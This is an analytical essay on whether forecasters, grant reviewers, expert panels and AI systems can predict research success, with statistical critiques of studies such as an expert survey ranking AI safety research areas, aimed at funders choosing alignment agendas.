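| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are only modest evidence for trusting the experts more about AI. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities by a factor of 65. But all four followed from language models improving faster than expected, and treated as a single observation they favour the experts by a factor of about three. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

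Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between those groups. The median still did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and individuals did not even beat one that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. Still, where an alignment question has past data, such as a monitor's catch rate on successive models, the organiser should compare the panel's forecasts with a trend line.

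### What the missing correlation means

Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter gave roughly the same estimates of that risk as the least accurate.

For performance weighting, the consequence follows from a little algebra. If expert $i$ gives the estimate $x_i$ and has weight $w_i$, and the $n$ weights add up to 1, then

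$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \bar{x} + n\operatorname{cov}(w,x).$$

When the weights are uncorrelated with the estimates, the weighted average equals the unweighted one. Weighting these participants by accuracy, as Cooke's method does, would therefore have barely changed the average long-range estimate, while relying on fewer people. The choice of whom to invite affects the estimate far more. A panel of superforecasters puts extinction risk at 1% and a panel of experts puts it at 6%, and their records give no reason to prefer either group.

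This does not prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to distant questions. The correlation is with people's opinions, and nobody will know for decades which opinions were right. Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure skill well. Suppose that skill has a true correlation of 0.3 with long-range views, but that only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The expected correlation in the data is then $0.3\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.15$, which a study of 169 people would fail to distinguish from zero about half the time. The participants were also a select group, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations lower. A difference between good and bad forecasters may not show up in a group of good ones.

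Another reason to expect a correlation near zero is that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators. People who make the same short-range forecasts get the same scores, however much they disagree about 2100, so scores on most of these questions could not have distinguished the two groups.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to search for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. An alignment funder can copy this method cheaply by asking each rater which result in the next two years would most change their rating of an agenda. If two raters name the same experiment but expect different results, that experiment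 is probably worth funding.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Reciprocal scoring rewards effort on questions that will not resolve in time. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict the other group's median is to work out the true answer.

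Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, model a forecaster who cares about the truth $\theta$ with strength $\alpha$ and about matching the others' average $\bar f$ with strength $\pi$, which grows with the prize. Her best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

If she believes that her own evidence and everyone else's is unbiased, both expectations equal her own estimate and she reports it honestly. But if everyone else relies on a source that is off by $b$, and only she knows it, her best forecast is off by $\pi b/(\alpha+\pi)$. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth does, she repeats 90% of an error she knows about. A bigger prize makes people work harder, but it also discourages dissent.

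The same problem affects private information, which is worth using only if the other group is likely to have it too. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. An alignment panel might have ten people on each side, which would raise that chance to 35%.

In the researchers' first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as the oil price, whose values would be known in less than four weeks. One group was told it would be scored against the outcomes, another that it would be scored against a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that accuracy would not count. The first two groups' median forecasts were equally accurate and better than the third group's. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the reciprocal scoring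 group did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes. The superforecasters on the panel, however, had an incentive to predict the outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people try to be accurate when they must match a panel with that incentive. Getting accurate forecasts from two panels that are scored only against each other is harder.

The second study had that harder design. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Agreement between the independent teams did not protect against error, because both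 teams read the same epidemiological models and news.

It is harder to tell whether the teams ranked the policies correctly. Later research supported the teams' judgment that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had rated the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief.

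Some related schemes work better when only a minority knows the answer. Drazen Prelec and colleagues ask people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people may wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but also expect to be outnumbered, so "no" is more popular than predicted. The method cannot help if everyone on the panel is wrong.

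The wording of the COVID-19 questions is worth copying whatever incentives forecasters have. A forecaster may predict more deaths "if there is a mask mandate" than if there isn't, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues told forecasters to assume that each policy began immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Similarly, large grants for AI control are more likely if models have already attempted sabotage. Raters should therefore compare the risk if a grant is made tomorrow with the risk if it isn't.

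### Expert panels on AI progress

The tournament was a single snapshot of opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its successor, a monthly survey that asks computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters for numerical forecasts about AI and compares them with the public's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered a question they had first answered in summer 2025, which shows how their views had changed. Questions that resolve within a year or two will also give individual panellists track records in AI forecasting, which an organiser could use when recruiting from such a panel.

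Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misread. For one question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, but the first report presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected the error after readers pointed it out.

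### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of AI forecasters ("bots") with a team of ten professionals. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so zero means parity and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
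| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26 the difference is 0.3%, which Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* to be far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems then took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest.

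The comparison was fair in one important way, because the organisers picked the ten best bots on one set of questions and compared them with the professionals on another (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). However, all the questions resolved within months.

A second comparison, the ForecastBench leaderboard, also puts several AI systems level with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see a prediction market's current price. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters comparing alignment agendas have no market price to start from.

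de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the machines' main advantage is speed. In half an hour a system can do research that would take him a week, and it can base nearly every step on historical frequencies. He also finds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that a person would make.

### AI members on a rating panel

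An organiser now has good reason to include AI systems for the short-range parts of a rating, such as whether a method will pass its next test. AI systems can also answer hundreds of calibration questions, which human experts will not. The share of true values inside a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points with ten questions and 1.7 points with 300. The questions must resolve after the system answers, since it may have read the answers to older ones.

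Choosing which forecasters to include matters more for bots than it did for the people in the 2022 tournament. In summer 2026 the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.5 and a team of two scored about −2, but larger teams of up to ten did no better, as one would expect if their errors overlap. Ten AI raters should therefore not get ten votes on a panel with ten people. Pooling the best few and counting the result as one member is safer.

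This record does not cover distant questions. An AI system's estimate of whether debate will scale to superintelligence is no better validated than a person's, and the system has learned from the same papers and arguments as the human panel, so its agreement adds little. Many of the systems are also made by companies whose own agendas are being rated. The organiser can publish the AI forecasts next to the human ones without merging them, as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does for political events. The organiser can also include each system's reasons so that the human raters can check them.

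## Tests of whether experts can pick successful research

A panel's ratings of alignment agendas are useful only if its members can tell promising research from unpromising before it is done. Researchers have tested this skill directly, mostly on single papers and grants, whose results arrive soon enough to check. Experts have done poorly when the options were close in quality and better when the options ranged from weak to strong.

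### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language-processing researchers to predict which of two competing methods from a published AI paper had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The researchers were split into groups of five, each covering one of five topics, including alignment. Each group judged 6 to 12 pairs from descriptions that left out the results, and each answer took about nine minutes.

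The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 right (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so they may be modestly better than chance but not highly accurate.

Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts by their answers to these same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the highest scorer would get 69% right on average. Agreement between experts lowers the top score expected by chance, but 60% is still no evidence that some of them had real skill. The experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts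 towards the majority.

In pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had lost, the experts often chose it because of its complexity. A panel that compares theoretical agendas with simple empirical ones could make the same mistake.

Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so they were usually similar. Whole agendas differ much more, which should make them easier to tell apart, but their outcomes are also much further in the future.

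### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system had written 24. Reviewers had already rated all of them as proposals. Each researcher received a randomly chosen idea within their preferred topics, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

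The ratings before and after were only weakly correlated:

| Rating | Human ideas | AI ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

With so few ideas, any of these figures could be off by 0.4. Disagreement among reviewers also pulls them towards zero. If half of the variation in each set of average ratings came from the choice of reviewers, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2.

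The change in average ratings is clearer. The AI's ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness as proposals, and the human ideas scored 4.8. Once the results were available, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8, although this last gap could be due to chance. A funder who relied on the first ratings would have strongly favoured the AI's ideas without getting better results.

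Reviewers of the proposals could not know whether a method would work, and many assumed that it would. They also almost entirely overlooked weaknesses that other reviewers noticed in the finished papers, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and poor generality. For six of the AI's ideas, an expensive study with human judges had to be replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

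Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the two sets of novelty ratings were uncorrelated even though novelty depends little on how an experiment turns out. Different reviewers probably just disagreed about what was new. Adding raters to a panel that rates agendas would help with that kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't make up for results that don't exist yet.

### Disagreement between grant reviewers

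Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications.

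That result is less damning than it sounds, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so none of them was bad. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined real reviews of all submitted proposals at the NIH and a second organisation. Over the full range of proposals, the reliability of the ratings was above 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 perfect agreement. When they kept only the top proposals, it often fell to zero. Reviewers evidently agree about which proposals are weak but disagree about how to rank the strong ones.

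### How funding decisions hide predictive skill

Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, so it matters whether their scores predict results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The relationship persisted after they controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions.

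Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a more negative conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones.

Both results are what one would expect if reviewers have moderate skill. Suppose that scores and later output have a correlation of $\rho$ across all proposals, and that the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction $u$ of its original size, the correlation among funded proposals is

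$$r = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

For normally distributed scores, this gives:

| Correlation among all proposals | Best half funded | Best fifth funded | Best tenth funded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

If reviewers' scores have a true correlation of 0.5 with how well proposals turn out, and a funder accepts the top-scoring tenth, the funded proposals will do 0.88 standard deviations better on average than proposals drawn at random from the whole pile. Yet a study of 50 of those grants would fail to find a significant correlation nearly two times in three, because it would leave out the rejected proposals, whose results nobody sees. A reader of that study could wrongly conclude that the reviewers were useless.

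The problem gets worse when staff also use information that the scores leave out. A proposal with a mediocre score then gets funded only if someone saw another strength in it, so funded proposals with mediocre scores do better than mediocre-scoring proposals in general. To measure reviewers' skill properly, a funder needs results from some proposals that it chose regardless of score. Si and colleagues' study met this condition because the researchers carried out both highly rated and poorly rated ideas.

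Fang and colleagues are still right that the scores help least in choosing among good proposals, which is what an agency has to do when it can fund only about a tenth of applications. An alignment funder can expect ratings to be more useful for removing weak proposals than for ordering a shortlist.

Citations are also a weak substitute for what an alignment funder wants, because an agenda could attract thousands of them without making any AI system safer. They come from the same research community as the reviewers, so a fashion shared by the reviewers and the researchers citing the work would make the reviewers' scores look accurate.

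### Programme directors at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, lets its programme directors overrule external reviewers' scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2018), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied the directors' choices using the agency's internal records. Directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. For example, a typical director would lean towards a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 over one with 4, 4 and 3, although both have the same average. This gave the agency a more uncertain and more creative portfolio than ranking proposals by average score would have produced.

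This does not show that directors pick successful projects better than reviewers do, because we don't know how the proposals they passed over would have turned out. The preference does make sense for a funder that can stop projects early. If a project costs 15 and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 100, paying the whole cost up front loses 5 on average. But if spending the first 3 reveals whether the project will work, the funder spends the other 12 only 10% of the time. The expected cost falls to 4.2, and the project is worth starting.

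ARPA-E resembles alignment funding more than the NIH does, because each of its programmes is a set of projects with a common technical aim, much like an agenda. But its directors could look at prototypes and costs when deciding whether to stop a project. A director of an alignment programme would have trouble finding an equally good reason to stop one, particularly if the work is meant for systems that do not exist yet.

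### Predicting which findings will replicate

The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) has small groups estimate the chance that a published finding in the social sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. Following the IDEA protocol, group members make private estimates before and after a discussion. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports a validation test in which the groups classified 84% of 25 claims correctly.

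Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, collected judgments about early pandemic research and then ran 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are below the 84% in the previous test, which suggests that new and fast-moving fields, such as alignment, are harder to judge.

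Replication is easier to predict than the success of a proposal because the judges can see the original result, the sample size and the strength of the evidence, and because the claims range from solid to hopeless. The method should transfer best to similar questions, such as whether a published interpretability result will hold in another model. It offers much less help in predicting what a line of research will find.

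### AI safety researchers judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested agreement among people an alignment funder might consult. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals for empirical safety research, all written by an AI model. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other two researchers, whom they had not talked to.

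| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it seems to have made confidence more informative. Only researchers who were strongly confident after the discussion agreed with outsiders clearly more often than chance, a result based on 65 comparisons. An organiser who copies the procedure should therefore also record each rater's confidence.

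As in the NIH experiment, the absence of the weakest proposals partly explains the low agreement. An AI system had filtered the proposals for quality in several rounds before the researchers saw them. Agreement was much higher, at around 80%, when a researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points out of five.

The discussion transcripts show why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. But 37% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work, all of which an organiser could reduce with better materials and a short literature summary.

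None of this tests accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals.

### AI systems as judges of research

Training on past results clearly helps AI systems compare ideas. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 77% of their full set of 1,585 pairs. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, it got 21 right, and coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Untrained frontier models scored about 52% or slightly better on the published pairs. The paper's description of this as random guessing understates their performance, because they got credit only if they gave the same correct answer with the two ideas in either order. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%.

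Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that even a small model can learn to pick the better of two methods. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which then chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. The main test pairs came from the same years as the training pairs, so the test only partly measured forecasting. They also report that the skill carried over to newer results outside language processing.

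These systems predict benchmark scores, but many alignment agendas have no benchmark. The alternative is to test whether a model agrees with people. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave to the papers behind 1,099 reconstructed proposals. In the TASTE study, models had to match the preferences of confident safety researchers on 92 pairs where the scores differed clearly. Other researchers matched them 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time. Every other model was within the range of chance.

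Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. On the same-question pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. A funder who uses a model to rate responses to a call for proposals may therefore be measuring how closely applicants followed the call.

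Newer models are better at designing experiments than at choosing what to study. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts a fixed research problem and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt at each task. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

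*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched what researchers published in 2026 in broad direction, but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, the test measures resemblance to the work people went on to do. A model can name the popular directions without being able to tell which deserve funding, and a better approach that nobody tried would get no credit.

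Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks included planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

Models can also be biased in favour of their own work when they judge it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. Many applicants now write with AI, so an organiser should at least avoid having a model judge proposals it helped to write.

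When experiments take little time and computing power, there may be little need to predict their results. Chen and colleagues set automated researchers to work on known alignment failures. These systems could test a method with about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and starting them from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve their results. Expert ratings matter most for agendas where a fair test takes years or has to wait for stronger models.

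### From single papers to whole agendas

Poor predictions about papers do not necessarily mean poor predictions about agendas. Suppose that a share $a$ of the variation in projects' success comes from the agenda they belong to, and the rest is independent luck and detail. Someone who knew exactly how good each agenda was could predict the average success of $n$ projects with a correlation of

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{a}{a+(1-a)/n}}.$$

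If $a$ is 10%, the correlation is 0.32 for a single project and 0.83 for the average of 20, because luck mostly averages out. So an expert who looks barely better than chance on individual papers could still be good at comparing agendas.

Experts have few chances to learn how to judge a whole agenda. Researchers see the results of hundreds of papers and can learn from their mistakes, but few have watched even one alignment agenda through to a clear success or failure. The projects in an agenda also share assumptions, for example that a monitor that catches misbehavior in today's models will also catch it in much stronger ones. If such an assumption is false, the agenda can fail even if every project succeeds on its own terms.

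A funder could check the testable part of raters' judgment by asking them to predict what share of each agenda's announced experiments will meet their stated goals within two years. The funder would then commission those experiments for low-rated agendas as well as high-rated ones. Twenty agendas would give 190 pairs to compare but only 20 outcomes, so it would take several rounds to tell good raters from lucky ones.

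## Surveys in which AI safety experts rated research

Nobody has yet run that kind of test on people who rate alignment agendas. Funders can draw on a few exercises, all since 2022, in which AI safety experts rated research areas, projects, risks or past grants. None of the organisers checked the ratings against later results, so readers can only check how stable each ranking is and whether different groups of experts agree.

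### A survey of 105 research areas

The most detailed ranking, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It divides technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. The team invited 515 researchers, starting with those listed first on the papers it had chosen as examples of each area, and 53 took part. Each respondent picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

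For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an "additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" should bring "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

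O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, and ranked the other 76. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first. The next four were tests of whether models can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, tests for deception and scheming, tools for monitoring AI agents, and tests of hacking ability.

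Both questions measure how sure people are that a threshold will be passed, but not by how much. Someone certain that an area would reduce the risk just enough to count as "significant" should answer 5, while someone who sees even odds of an enormous reduction might answer 3. Under the harm threshold, an accident that kills 101 people also counts the same as human extinction.

Besides the usual problem with multiplying ordinal ratings, the promise score combines questions about different outcomes. The importance question is about solving a problem, but the tractability question is only about making progress on it. If $10 million would buy visible progress on a problem that will take 20 years to solve, the area's score still reflects the full importance of solving it.

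### How much one vote matters

Forecasting new abilities came first with a score of 21.25, based on three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings that averaged 4.25. If one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the score would have been 19.83 and the area would have come third. A neutral answer from that person would have put it sixth. At least one other person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had given a neutral importance rating, the area would have tied for fourth.

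CBRN tests ranked second, based on three ratings for each question. Raising one importance rating by a step would have moved them to first, and lowering one by a step would have moved them to fifth.

A standard error gives a more general measure. If people's ratings of importance and tractability are unrelated, the standard error of the promise score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\bar T^{2}\,\frac{s_I^{2}}{n_I}+\bar I^{2}\,\frac{s_T^{2}}{n_T}},$$

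where $\bar I$ and $\bar T$ are the average ratings, $s^2$ their variances and $n$ the numbers of ratings. The fourth-placed area, monitoring AI agents, had nine ratings on each question, with variances of 0.50 and 0.44. Its score of 19.7 has a standard error of 1.4, so a 95% interval runs from about 16.9 to 22.5. The scores of all the top 16 areas fall inside that interval, and this was one of the five areas on which the experts agreed most.

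The formula does not work for the first-placed area, because three identical answers have a variance of zero, which would imply that its importance is known exactly. Assuming a variance of 0.5 for both questions gives a standard error of 2.5, more than the gap between first and fifth place.

Averages of three ratings also vary more by chance than averages of 15, so areas with few ratings tend to collect at both ends of a ranking. Four of the top five areas had no more than four ratings on either question, and so did all of the bottom four. A common correction pulls each average towards the overall average, and pulls harder when there are few ratings. One simple way to do this is to give every area four imaginary raters whose answers match the survey's averages, about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability:

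| Area | Ratings (importance, tractability) | Published score and rank | Corrected score and rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9, 9 | 19.7 (4th) | 17.7 (1st) |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16, 16 | 18.6 (6th) | 17.5 (2nd) |
| Forecasting new abilities | 3, 4 | 21.3 (1st) | 16.8 (3rd) |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4, 4 | 20.2 (3rd) | 16.7 (4th) |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14, 15 | 17.4 (14th) | 16.5 (5th) |
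| CBRN tests | 3, 3 | 20.2 (2nd) | 16.2 (8th) |

The choice of four imaginary raters is somewhat arbitrary, but monitoring AI agents still comes first with two. The corrected scores are too close together for this order to be reliable either.

### Who rated what

The correction does not adjust for who chose to rate each area. Respondents picked their own categories, so different people rated different parts of the list, and generous raters raise every area in their category. The CBRN, deception and hacking tests hold three of the top five places. They appear to belong to one category, and each had three or four raters, so all three places may depend on the same four people.

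Respondents may also favour their own fields, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 agreed with both statements for at least one area, and O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal. But respondents rated about ten areas each, mostly in fields they had chosen to work in. Someone who would agree with both statements for 40% of areas has a 99% chance of doing so for at least one of ten.

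The 29 missing areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. They also include methods for limiting the concentration of power and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. These areas are missing only because few respondents chose to rate them.

The published list of the 15 most promising areas has an error too. Areas on the list were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two of them averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Exactly 15 areas do meet the criterion, including two that are not on the list.

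### What the survey does support

Comparisons within a category are more reliable than the overall ranking because mostly the same people rated the areas within a category. In scalable oversight, for example, ten people gave debate an average importance rating of 4.1, and nine gave recursive reward modelling an average of 3.2. A generous group of raters would raise both averages without changing the difference between them.

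Several of the areas correspond to alignment agendas:

| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Studying misalignment in simplified models | 22 | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
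| Iterated distillation and amplification | 47 | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| Recursive reward modelling | 63 | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) |

Control ranks 17 places above debate, although debate scored slightly higher on importance. Control leads only because it scored 0.75 higher on tractability. If ratings within each group have a variance of about 1, that difference has a standard error of 0.59, so chance could easily explain it. The table gives no good reason to fund control ahead of debate.

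Some broad patterns are more reliable. Evaluation methods, monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities all had at least nine ratings on each question, high averages and little disagreement. Theoretical work did worse, even where ten or more experts rated it. Formal verification came 54th, and applying control theory to AI safety came 72nd.

A research area can have a low average rating and still have strong supporters. Twelve people rated work on AI architectures whose safety can be verified, and their answers on tractability had an average of 3.3 and a variance of 2.97. An even split between 1s and 5s would give a variance of a little over 4, so some of the twelve were enthusiastic and others thought funding it would achieve almost nothing.

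Experts also rated some areas as important but hard to advance. Access control for AI systems tied for third on importance, at 4.75, but ranked only 44th on promise because it scored 2.75 on tractability. A two-point gap is large even with only four raters. Supply-chain security scored 4.57 on importance and 3.00 on tractability. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data and models while they are in use, scored 4.57 and 3.43.

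The tractability question assumed a budget of $10 million over two years, which lowers the scores of slow or expensive research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for such work. A low tractability score therefore doesn't mean that $100 million over ten years would be wasted, and a funder with that budget would have to ask the question again with its own figures.

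### Security projects scored in a workshop

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked 68 projects for securing AI systems. Only a few overlap with alignment, such as permission frameworks for AI agents and provable limits on what a misaligned system can do. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of each project in a workshop, and seven others estimated the effort it would take. The researchers then counted the public efforts already under way and calculated

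$$\text{cost-effectiveness}=\frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort}\times(\text{existing efforts}+1)}.$$

Before averaging, they replaced importance scores of 1 to 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. This gives each level a definite size, which is needed to multiply or divide scores. It also means a single 5 can outweigh all the other scores.

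A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, with an average score of 46.89. The published average and standard deviations fit only one set of answers: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the strategy would have ranked seventh. On the original scale, the strategy averages 4.0, which is lower than the 4.4 for confidential computing, which nobody scored below 4.

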